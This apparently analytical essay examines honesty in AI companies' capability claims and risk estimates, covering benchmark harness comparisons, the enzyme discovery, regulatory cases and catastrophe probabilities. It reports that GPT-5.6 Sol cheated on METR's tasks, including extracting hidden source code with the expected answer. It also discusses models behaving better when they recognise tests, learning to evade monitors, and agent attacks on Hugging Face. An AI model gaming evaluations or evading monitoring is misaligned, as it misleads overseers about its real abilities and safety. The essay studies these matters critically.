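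Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, but other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim.

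Sellke's phrase was accurate, though most readers would have misunderstood it. Weil's version was false. If Weil believed it, he told a negligent falsehood in Saul's sense, because he ran science at the company and could have asked Bloom before posting.

Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bloom said only that the model had found references. People at OpenAI, not the model, presented these as new solutions. Finding a paper that the keeper of the list had missed is also useful.

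### GPT-6 Astra and the puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9 percent. On the same test, its results table listed 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

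The foundation had run Astra with two different harnesses, meaning the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning as well, with long games condensed | 99.9% |

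The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8 percent came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement disclosed Astra's setup but did not tell readers that the older models had used a different one, so the comparison was misleading even though each number was true. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. It also reported that Opus 5 had cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the harness probably explains much of the gap between Astra and Opus 5.

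OpenAI made a reasonable case for its own setup before Astra's release. The standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3 percent with the memory settings that OpenAI uses in its products. The higher kind of score is arguably more important for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best, while the standard score is better for comparing models. The foundation now publishes both, and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

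Other figures in the announcement changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Some changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and that most tests vary by a few points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers found that the system card didn't say how many questions the hallucination test contained, so outsiders could hardly check this explanation.

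### Claude and the enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei wrote on X that the discovery might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

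Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours and chose 20 candidates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. In their experiments, the repeats were highly active during infection. Nobody has established what the system does or shown that it edits genes.

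Anthropic acknowledged some of these limits. It said at the launch that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The same day, Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

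A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He says he can't show that Anthropic took his work, and thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's wording suggests. Scripps News reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

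If Mestre is right about his research, Claude was not the first to find the system, but he had not published, so Anthropic could have sincerely believed it was. The word "autonomously" is harder to defend. The transcripts are good evidence that an agent spotted the pattern by itself. But people chose the enzyme family, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the six authors are senior experts in the field. Anthropic could let outsiders judge how much the experts contributed by releasing the full prompts and transcripts. An independent check of the training data could address Mestre's other suspicion.

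Claims about how independently a model works also matter for safety, because a model that makes biological discoveries unaided could be dangerous in the hands of a novice, while one that needs expert guidance is less so.

### Sceptics overtaken by results

Eleven months after the Erdős episode, OpenAI announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier result was 240, and before that 246 had stood for more than a decade. OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can check it. Until then, it had been easy to conclude from the episode that models could only look up mathematics that people had already done, and Olson's column had begun by saying that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

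The ARC Prize Foundation wrongly predicted that models would continue to need more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. The foundation described its mistake in the article that reported this result.

Mistakes like these can do as much harm as hype. A legislator who hears that AI hacking is a marketing story has no reason to make companies report it. A company may also want to understate a dangerous ability, because a high score would require expensive safeguards. It could easily do so by testing the model with a bare harness, meaning few tools and little supporting software.

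### Conditions, failures and checkers

Anyone who claims that a model can do something should state the test conditions, the failures, and who checked the result. People who claim that a model can't do something should do the same, and should also name the model and the date.

A company that publishes a test score should say which version of the model took the test. In 2025 critics accused Meta of reporting scores from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the one it released. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun later said the company had "fudged" the results. If a company revises a score, it should also explain what changed in the test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, proposed this after Astra's figures changed.

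Readers also need to know who funded a test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent on the test, and o3 scored just over 25 percent. None of this shows that the score was wrong, but readers would have wanted more checking if they had known about the funding.

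Anthropic did better with an experiment to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. It reported success on 14 of 15 targets and had two outside laboratories test the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

By the same standard, OpenAI could have written in one sentence that Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's memory settings and 62.7 percent on the standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8 percent, and that the ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra's tests. That would have informed both the people who thought the result was hype and the people who thought it was AGI.

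### Enforcement against false AI claims

US agencies already punish companies for lying about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles false statements to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles deceptive claims to customers.

| Target | Claim | What the agency alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | It used AI and clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
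| DoNotPay (FTC, September 2024) | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Evolv (FTC, November 2024) | Its AI scanners could reliably detect weapons | It overstated what they could detect | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| Presto Automation (SEC, January 2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order without a fine |
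| Founder of the shopping app Nate (SEC and Justice Department, April 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers did it by hand | Civil suit and criminal charges |
| Workado (FTC, April 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | A test found 53 percent | Order to keep evidence for its claims |
| Air AI (FTC, August 2025) | Its software could replace sales staff and make buyers money | Many buyers lost money | Lawsuit |

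Most of these companies sold products that didn't work as described or that they hadn't tested. Such cases are fairly easy to prove because investigators can compare the claim with the product. Frontier developers' models usually work, and the developers tend to exaggerate through a comparison or an adverb. OpenAI could defend the 99.9 percent figure by pointing to the foundation's table and to its footnote. A dispute over "autonomously" would depend on expert opinion about how much direction counts as high-level.

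The FTC and SEC are also limited in how well they can police exaggerated claims about AI. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, and a claim about a virus enzyme may not count as material, because few people subscribe to Claude for that reason. The SEC can pursue private companies, as the Nate case shows, but it sees much less of what they tell investors than of what public companies disclose in filings. The FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could test whether deception law covers claims like these.

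## Stating uncertainty about catastrophe truthfully

Nobody can check whether AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, because there are no past cases to count and, if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to evaluate the forecast. By contrast, anyone with the puzzle games and enough money can check whether GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 percent on them.

Someone who gives a probability of catastrophe is reporting how strongly she believes it will happen. "I think there is a 10 percent chance" is sincere if she would act on 10 percent rather than on 1 or 50, even if no study produced the figure. It misleads people who take it for a measurement, so she should say what it rests on, even if that is only her own judgement after years in the field. If she chose 10 percent because it sounds serious without sounding mad, her claim is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, made without concern for whether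 it is true.

Outsiders can still learn something about how well a company forecasts if it publishes probabilities for events that will or won't happen within a year, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. If the events it rates at 10 percent happen about one time in ten, the company has some forecasting skill. A good record on these events would not prove its estimate of extinction risk right, but a bad one would be a good reason to doubt that estimate.

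### Where the doubt comes from

Suppose again that a model hid its actions in 15 of 500 test tasks. Because 500 tasks are only a sample, the true rate on such tasks could be roughly 2 to 5 percent. Statisticians call this uncertainty within a model, where "model" means a set of assumptions about the world, not an AI system. The main assumption here is that the test tasks resemble real ones. More tests will narrow the range. Readers need to be told the range along with the rate.

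But the assumption may be wrong. If the AI recognised the tests and behaved better because of them, it might hide its actions in 20 percent of real tasks, and another 5,000 tests of the same kind would only make the company surer of the wrong figure. This is uncertainty about which assumption is right. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the AI showed elevated awareness of being evaluated, though less than some other recent models, and judges that this probably did not undermine its conclusions much. Readers need to know what the answer would be under each plausible assumption, and what evidence would show which one is right. Most uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is of this kind, because the risk depends on whether future systems will pursue goals of their own and whether people could stop them.

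Experts also disagree with one another. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Yann LeCun thinks the idea is nonsense. Experts often disagree because they start from different assumptions, but some also have better access to evidence, and some have money at stake. Readers need to know the full range of opinion, the main reason for it, and how the experts were chosen, so a company misleads them if it quotes only the most reassuring expert.

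### What people at Anthropic have said

In a 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei gave a numerical estimate of the chance that AI goes wrong. He gave a higher one two years later, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, posted his own estimate on X in September 2026, the day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Anthropic itself describes the risk in words rather than numbers.

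| Who and when | Estimate | Of what | Which AI, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | Things go wrong | Future AI, no date |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Future AI, no date |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | AI in general, within a decade |
| Claude Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | "Very low" | Serious harm that a model's misaligned actions substantially enable | Anthropic's own models, no date |
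| Same card | "Low but still not negligible" | Catastrophe from known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Models like Opus 5, with safeguards on |

Journalists often merge Amodei's answers into a range. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as 10 to 25 percent. But the two figures match remarks he made two years apart, and neither remark was about extinction alone. A reader would naturally assume he had worked out a lower and an upper limit.

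In 2025 Amodei also gave a 75 percent chance that things would go "really, really well". That and his 25 percent add up to 100, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, such as AI that cures diseases but destroys half of all entry-level office jobs, which he has also said could happen. His numbers make sense as a rough way of saying that he is hopeful but seriously worried. Someone who means that should say so, because percentages suggest a calculation.

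According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that he "used to" give unconditional probabilities, but that a 10 percent chance sounds like a roll of the dice. He now prefers to say that the risk is very low if the industry and governments take the right path, and higher than 10 percent if they take the wrong one. This is more informative, since it tells people that the outcome depends on what they do, but it leaves out how likely he thinks the wrong path is. Suppose the risk is 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one, and the world has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right one. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40, or 17.2 percent. If a developer publishes only the two conditional figures, optimists can assume that the risk is 2 percent.

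Hubinger was more exact than Amodei because he named the event and the period. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to get one. That statement is arguably more useful than his number, since other specialists can dispute it by describing a plan. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that he presented the estimate as his own view and later added that the risk from today's models is low. CBS News did not include the remark about today's models. A caveat that important belongs in the original post, because many people who read the post will never see the follow-up.

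According to Axios, researchers can use a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to express enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears a safety alarm, since almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The public is not far wrong, because if engineers know too little about a plane to put its risk of crashing below 10 percent, passengers should still stay off it. But researchers should say whether their 10 percent comes from signs of danger or from a lack of evidence either way, because in the second case a few years of research could change the estimate a great deal.

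### How they can all be sincere

One person could believe both Hubinger's estimate and the card's description of the risk as "very low", though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent this year and will grow by half every year as models improve. The chance would be about 3.8 percent in the tenth year and about 11 percent over the whole decade. She could honestly call the risk from present models very low and the risk over ten years more than 10 percent.

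The statements mislead because different people hear different ones. A hospital administrator considering buying Claude may read the card and conclude that Anthropic's staff aren't worried. A voter who has heard only about Hubinger's post may conclude that the chatbot on her phone could kill her. Someone who sees both will probably decide that the company or the researcher is lying. Anthropic could prevent most of this by adding two sentences to the card: "This rating covers the models we have now. Some of our senior researchers put the risk of human extinction from future AI above 10 percent within a decade." It has told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, so it has little reason not to tell users.

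The card's section on alignment risk attaches no number to the word "low", so two managers could sign the same assessment while one means one in 100 and the other one in 100,000. Anthropic adds that the risk is higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, but readers can't tell by how much. Three weeks after the card came out, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Webull adds that greater uncertainty was part of the reason. A rating can therefore rise because staff found something bad or because they became less sure, and readers can't tell which from the rating alone.

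Anthropic lets outsiders contradict its risk ratings in public, which few companies do. In its February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and it gave METR unpublished material to check this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that its analysis had significant problems with rigour. The rating could still be correct, but readers now know that the argument for it did not convince a well-informed reviewer.

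### Half say 1 percent and half say 30

Suppose a company asks 200 of its staff how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe. Half say 1 percent and half say 30 percent. The company announces that its staff put the risk at 15.5 percent on average.

The arithmetic behind 15.5 percent is right, but nobody at the company believes that figure. It also depends on the method: averaging the odds geometrically, as some forecasters prefer, gives about 6 percent, and the median could be anything from 1 to 30 percent. A company could pick whichever result suited it and still describe its method accurately. The decimal point in 15.5 would also suggest more precision than two clusters of guesses can have.

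The average has one proper use. An outsider who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, and has to make a decision today, can reasonably act on 15.5 percent. But she should decide how much weight to give each group. She may know that the pessimists test the safeguards, or that the optimists sell the model, and she can't take this into account if the company has combined the groups into one average.

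She also needs to know what they disagree about. Suppose both groups think that a catastrophe is 40 percent likely if the model learns to fool its monitors, and practically impossible if it doesn't. The optimists give it a one in 40 chance of learning this (0.025 × 0.40 = 1 percent), and the pessimists three in four (0.75 × 0.40 = 30 percent). So they agree about nearly everything except the monitors. The company could publish something like this:

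> In March we asked 200 staff to estimate the chance that this model will cause more than 1,000 deaths within two years of release. We received 180 anonymous replies. Half put the chance at about 1 percent and half at about 30 percent. Our chief executive's estimate is 5 percent. The staff differ mainly over whether the model can learn to evade our monitoring. We are testing this and will publish the results by June. Until then we will not release the model.

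The statement defines the event and the period, identifies who answered, and describes what evidence could lead the two groups to agree. It also commits the company to an action that fits its doubts. If the chief executive released the model anyway, readers could ask why she had sided with the optimists.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of reporting doubt (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the testers score cheating.

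| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each interval shows the uncertainty within one scoring method. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows the uncertainty about which method is right, and it is much wider than the first interval. If METR had published only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40", it would have followed its usual practice and said nothing false, but readers would have thought it knew far more than it did. The interval in the middle row reaches more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust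 measurement.

METR nevertheless judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It explained which evidence had failed and which it was relying on instead, whereas people who admit doubt often leave readers with nothing to act on. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch, but said that if future models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to hide it.

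METR also acknowledges doubts about the report's independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The report's conclusion rests partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied, so an outsider has to trust both organisations to some extent.

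### What readers make of words and ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches probabilities to its words. "Very likely" means a chance of more than 90 percent, and "very unlikely" less than 10 percent. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The volunteers' answers were much closer to 50 percent than the definitions were, even among those who had the panel's table of definitions in front of them. Answers also varied with people's politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same shift towards 50 percent in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. When they printed the numerical range beside the word in each sentence, readers' answers came closer to the panel's definitions.

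The volunteers misread terms that had official definitions, so readers will probably do no better with "very low" on a system card. Those who trust Anthropic may take it to mean practically zero, while others may see an admission of danger. A developer can easily fix this by including a number every time, as in "very low (less than one in 1,000 a year)". It should not borrow the climate panel's scale, on which a 9 percent chance of extinction would count as very unlikely.

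Companies may worry that giving ranges makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants in all. People read a fact, such as an unemployment rate or a rise in global temperature, either alone or with a statement of its uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust only slightly, and the small loss of trust came mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A vague "this could be higher or lower" may therefore reduce trust in a company more than a range would.

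Those experiments used ordinary statistics about things people had already measured. A company estimating the chance that its own product will kill people is in a more awkward position, and its readers have more reason to be suspicious, so the effect may not be as small.

### Doubt as a reason to wait

Honest doubt can sound identical to doubt that a company manufactures to delay action. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". By then cigarette makers had spent years telling the public that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and paying for research that might point to other causes. They often said that more research was needed, which is true of almost any question.

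Developers who are honestly uncertain about catastrophic risk can say what result would settle the question, and they fund the research and publish what it finds. They admit that the danger could be greater than they think as well as smaller, and they express the same doubts in private as in public. When Coxon resigned, he claimed that AI executives voice fears among themselves that they tone down for the press. If true, that would be a reason to doubt their cautious public statements.

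A manager at the company with two groups of staff might treat doubt as permission and say, "We don't know whether the risk is 1 percent or 30, so it is too early to restrict the model." In the earlier example of a model that would save 300 lives and might kill 10,000 people, deployment broke even at a 3 percent risk. Both ways of averaging the staff's views give a higher figure, so until the company has tested its monitors, the doubt is a reason to hold the model back. Opponents of AI can misuse doubt too, for example by saying that no test could ever satisfy them, which means they are no longer asking for evidence.

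A precise number can mislead people as badly as false doubt. Suppose a company reasons that a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, and its staff guess that each has a 10 to 50 percent chance of happening. Taking 30 percent for each and multiplying gives 0.243 percent, which looks like the result of a measurement. But using the low end for every step gives one in 100,000, and using the high end gives one in 32. The company should publish both ends of that range, say that staff guessed every step, and add that it may have missed another way for things to go wrong.

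## Warning of catastrophe while building the technology

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of other executives and researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that nobody forced them to sign. The statement contained no probability, date or promise, and all three companies went on to build much more powerful models.

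Critics make three charges against AI executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Some think the executives don't believe the warning, because anyone who did would stop. Some think they issue it because it is profitable. Others accept that they are sincere but object that they treat the warning as permission to continue. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a warning can be both sincere and profitable, and it can turn out to be true even if the executives don't believe it.

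### Whether anyone who believed it would stop

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) cites a March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them kept to it, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

People's actions are evidence of their beliefs, but someone who thinks AI may kill everybody has a reason to stop building it only if stopping would make that less likely. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks it would be 19.9 percent if her company closed. She can believe the warning and keep building AI. She can also want all companies to pause together but see no point in pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation, in which each company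 does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all slowed down.

The earliest warnings also came before the speakers had much to sell. Altman published his 2015 warning about superhuman AI ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei was studying AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark sounds flippant, though people joke about things that frighten them.

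The charge of insincerity is therefore weak when it concerns what these men fear. It is stronger when it concerns their belief that stopping would change nothing, because that belief is very convenient for anyone who runs an AI company.

### What a warning earns

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful, and a company that worries in public looks trustworthy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly describes the benefit to recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If the practice is real, a company does nothing wrong by gaining staff from it.

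Investors may reward warnings too. The historian of technology culture Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and winning the race he warned about. Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, and Anthropic's stock rose 5 percent that day (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026). Shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell because he had written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). His essay about slowing down may have worked partly as an advertisement, although one day's trading can't show what Amodei intended.

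Kayser-Bril argues more broadly that tobacco companies sowed doubt, while AI companies talk about future extinction to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement in September of that year and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. But the Act also places duties on developers whose models pose systemic risk, which doesn't fit well with his claim that the warnings are a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found that warnings of catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

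David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its heavier duties, and that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

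That is a good answer on SB 53, since Anthropic chose a law that burdens it more than it burdens start-ups. The matter isn't settled, though, because start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance, as Lawfare reports. Sacks would have a better case over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting them. It said it had never advocated a ban, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison (2026). Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from attackers, and it would also protect Anthropic's sales. When a company's warning also serves its interest, people have to examine the evidence for the danger, because the company's motive doesn't show whether the danger is real.

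### A warning treated as permission

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the employees wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate pause.

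Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself (The AI Daily Brief). This criticism is only partly fair. A company can delay its next model on its own, but it cannot check what a laboratory in another country is doing, so the employees were right that governments would have to help.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global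 agreement. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development needed to slow. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported the evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Sacks questioned Amodei's motives again. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered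 the Hardest Test*).

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow.

These steps look small beside the danger Amodei described. He had written that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of that time. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, but Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. It also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month.

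Amodei could answer that a company gains less safety by delaying alone than the industry would by delaying together, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to do less alone than he wants from everyone. But Anthropic can still make its own models safer by waiting, whatever OpenAI does. The charge of insufficiency is the strongest of the three, and people can measure the shortfall only because Amodei published both what he thinks is necessary and what his company is doing. He deserves credit for that candour, but telling people about a risk does not mean they have agreed to bear it.

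### "Someone will build it anyway"

The developers' main reply is that AI will arrive whatever one company does, so careful builders should lead. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic used a similar argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a version of this argument in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and do the research faster. Williams objected that, under a theory that judges only outcomes, George should accept, as if it did not matter that he would now be the one working on the weapons. Even if only outcomes count, George does good by working more slowly than the other chemist would. A company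 that uses the same argument to get to the front of the race is not slowing the work, so it has to show that leading makes the world safer.

Whether a careful company should build the technology depends partly on whether its entry makes other companies go faster. Suppose that if it stays out, a careless company will build a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of getting there first with a system that carries a 10 percent risk, so the overall risk falls to 15 percent (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20). But if the competition makes the careless company cut its testing, and the risk from its system rises to 32 percent, the overall risk becomes 21 percent and the careful company should have stayed out. The break-even point is 30 percent. This calculation favors joining, because it assumes that racing does not make the careful company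 any less careful.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks the good influence outweighs this, citing safety practices that rivals copied and choices in which Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, leading needs some further justification.

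The claim that others would build it at the same speed is also doubtful. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, each company's main competitor is the other, and since September both have said they want to slow down. Neither can keep citing the other as a reason to hurry unless it explains why it doubts the other's word. China is a better reason to hurry, but Amodei himself thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

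In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, suggests how a company can tell a necessary race from an imaginary one. It should write down in advance when it would stop racing, keep checking how close its rivals are, ask how bad it would be if a rival won, and seriously try the alternatives. Because the company's estimates may be wrong, he would not accept benefits that are 1.1 times the downsides, though ten times might be enough. He also says independent people should review the case, since those who have spent years building something find it hard to judge its dangers.

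OpenAI's 2018 charter included something like an exit condition, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Saunders considered the clause mostly unrealistic. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him, so outsiders could not tell whether the condition had been met.

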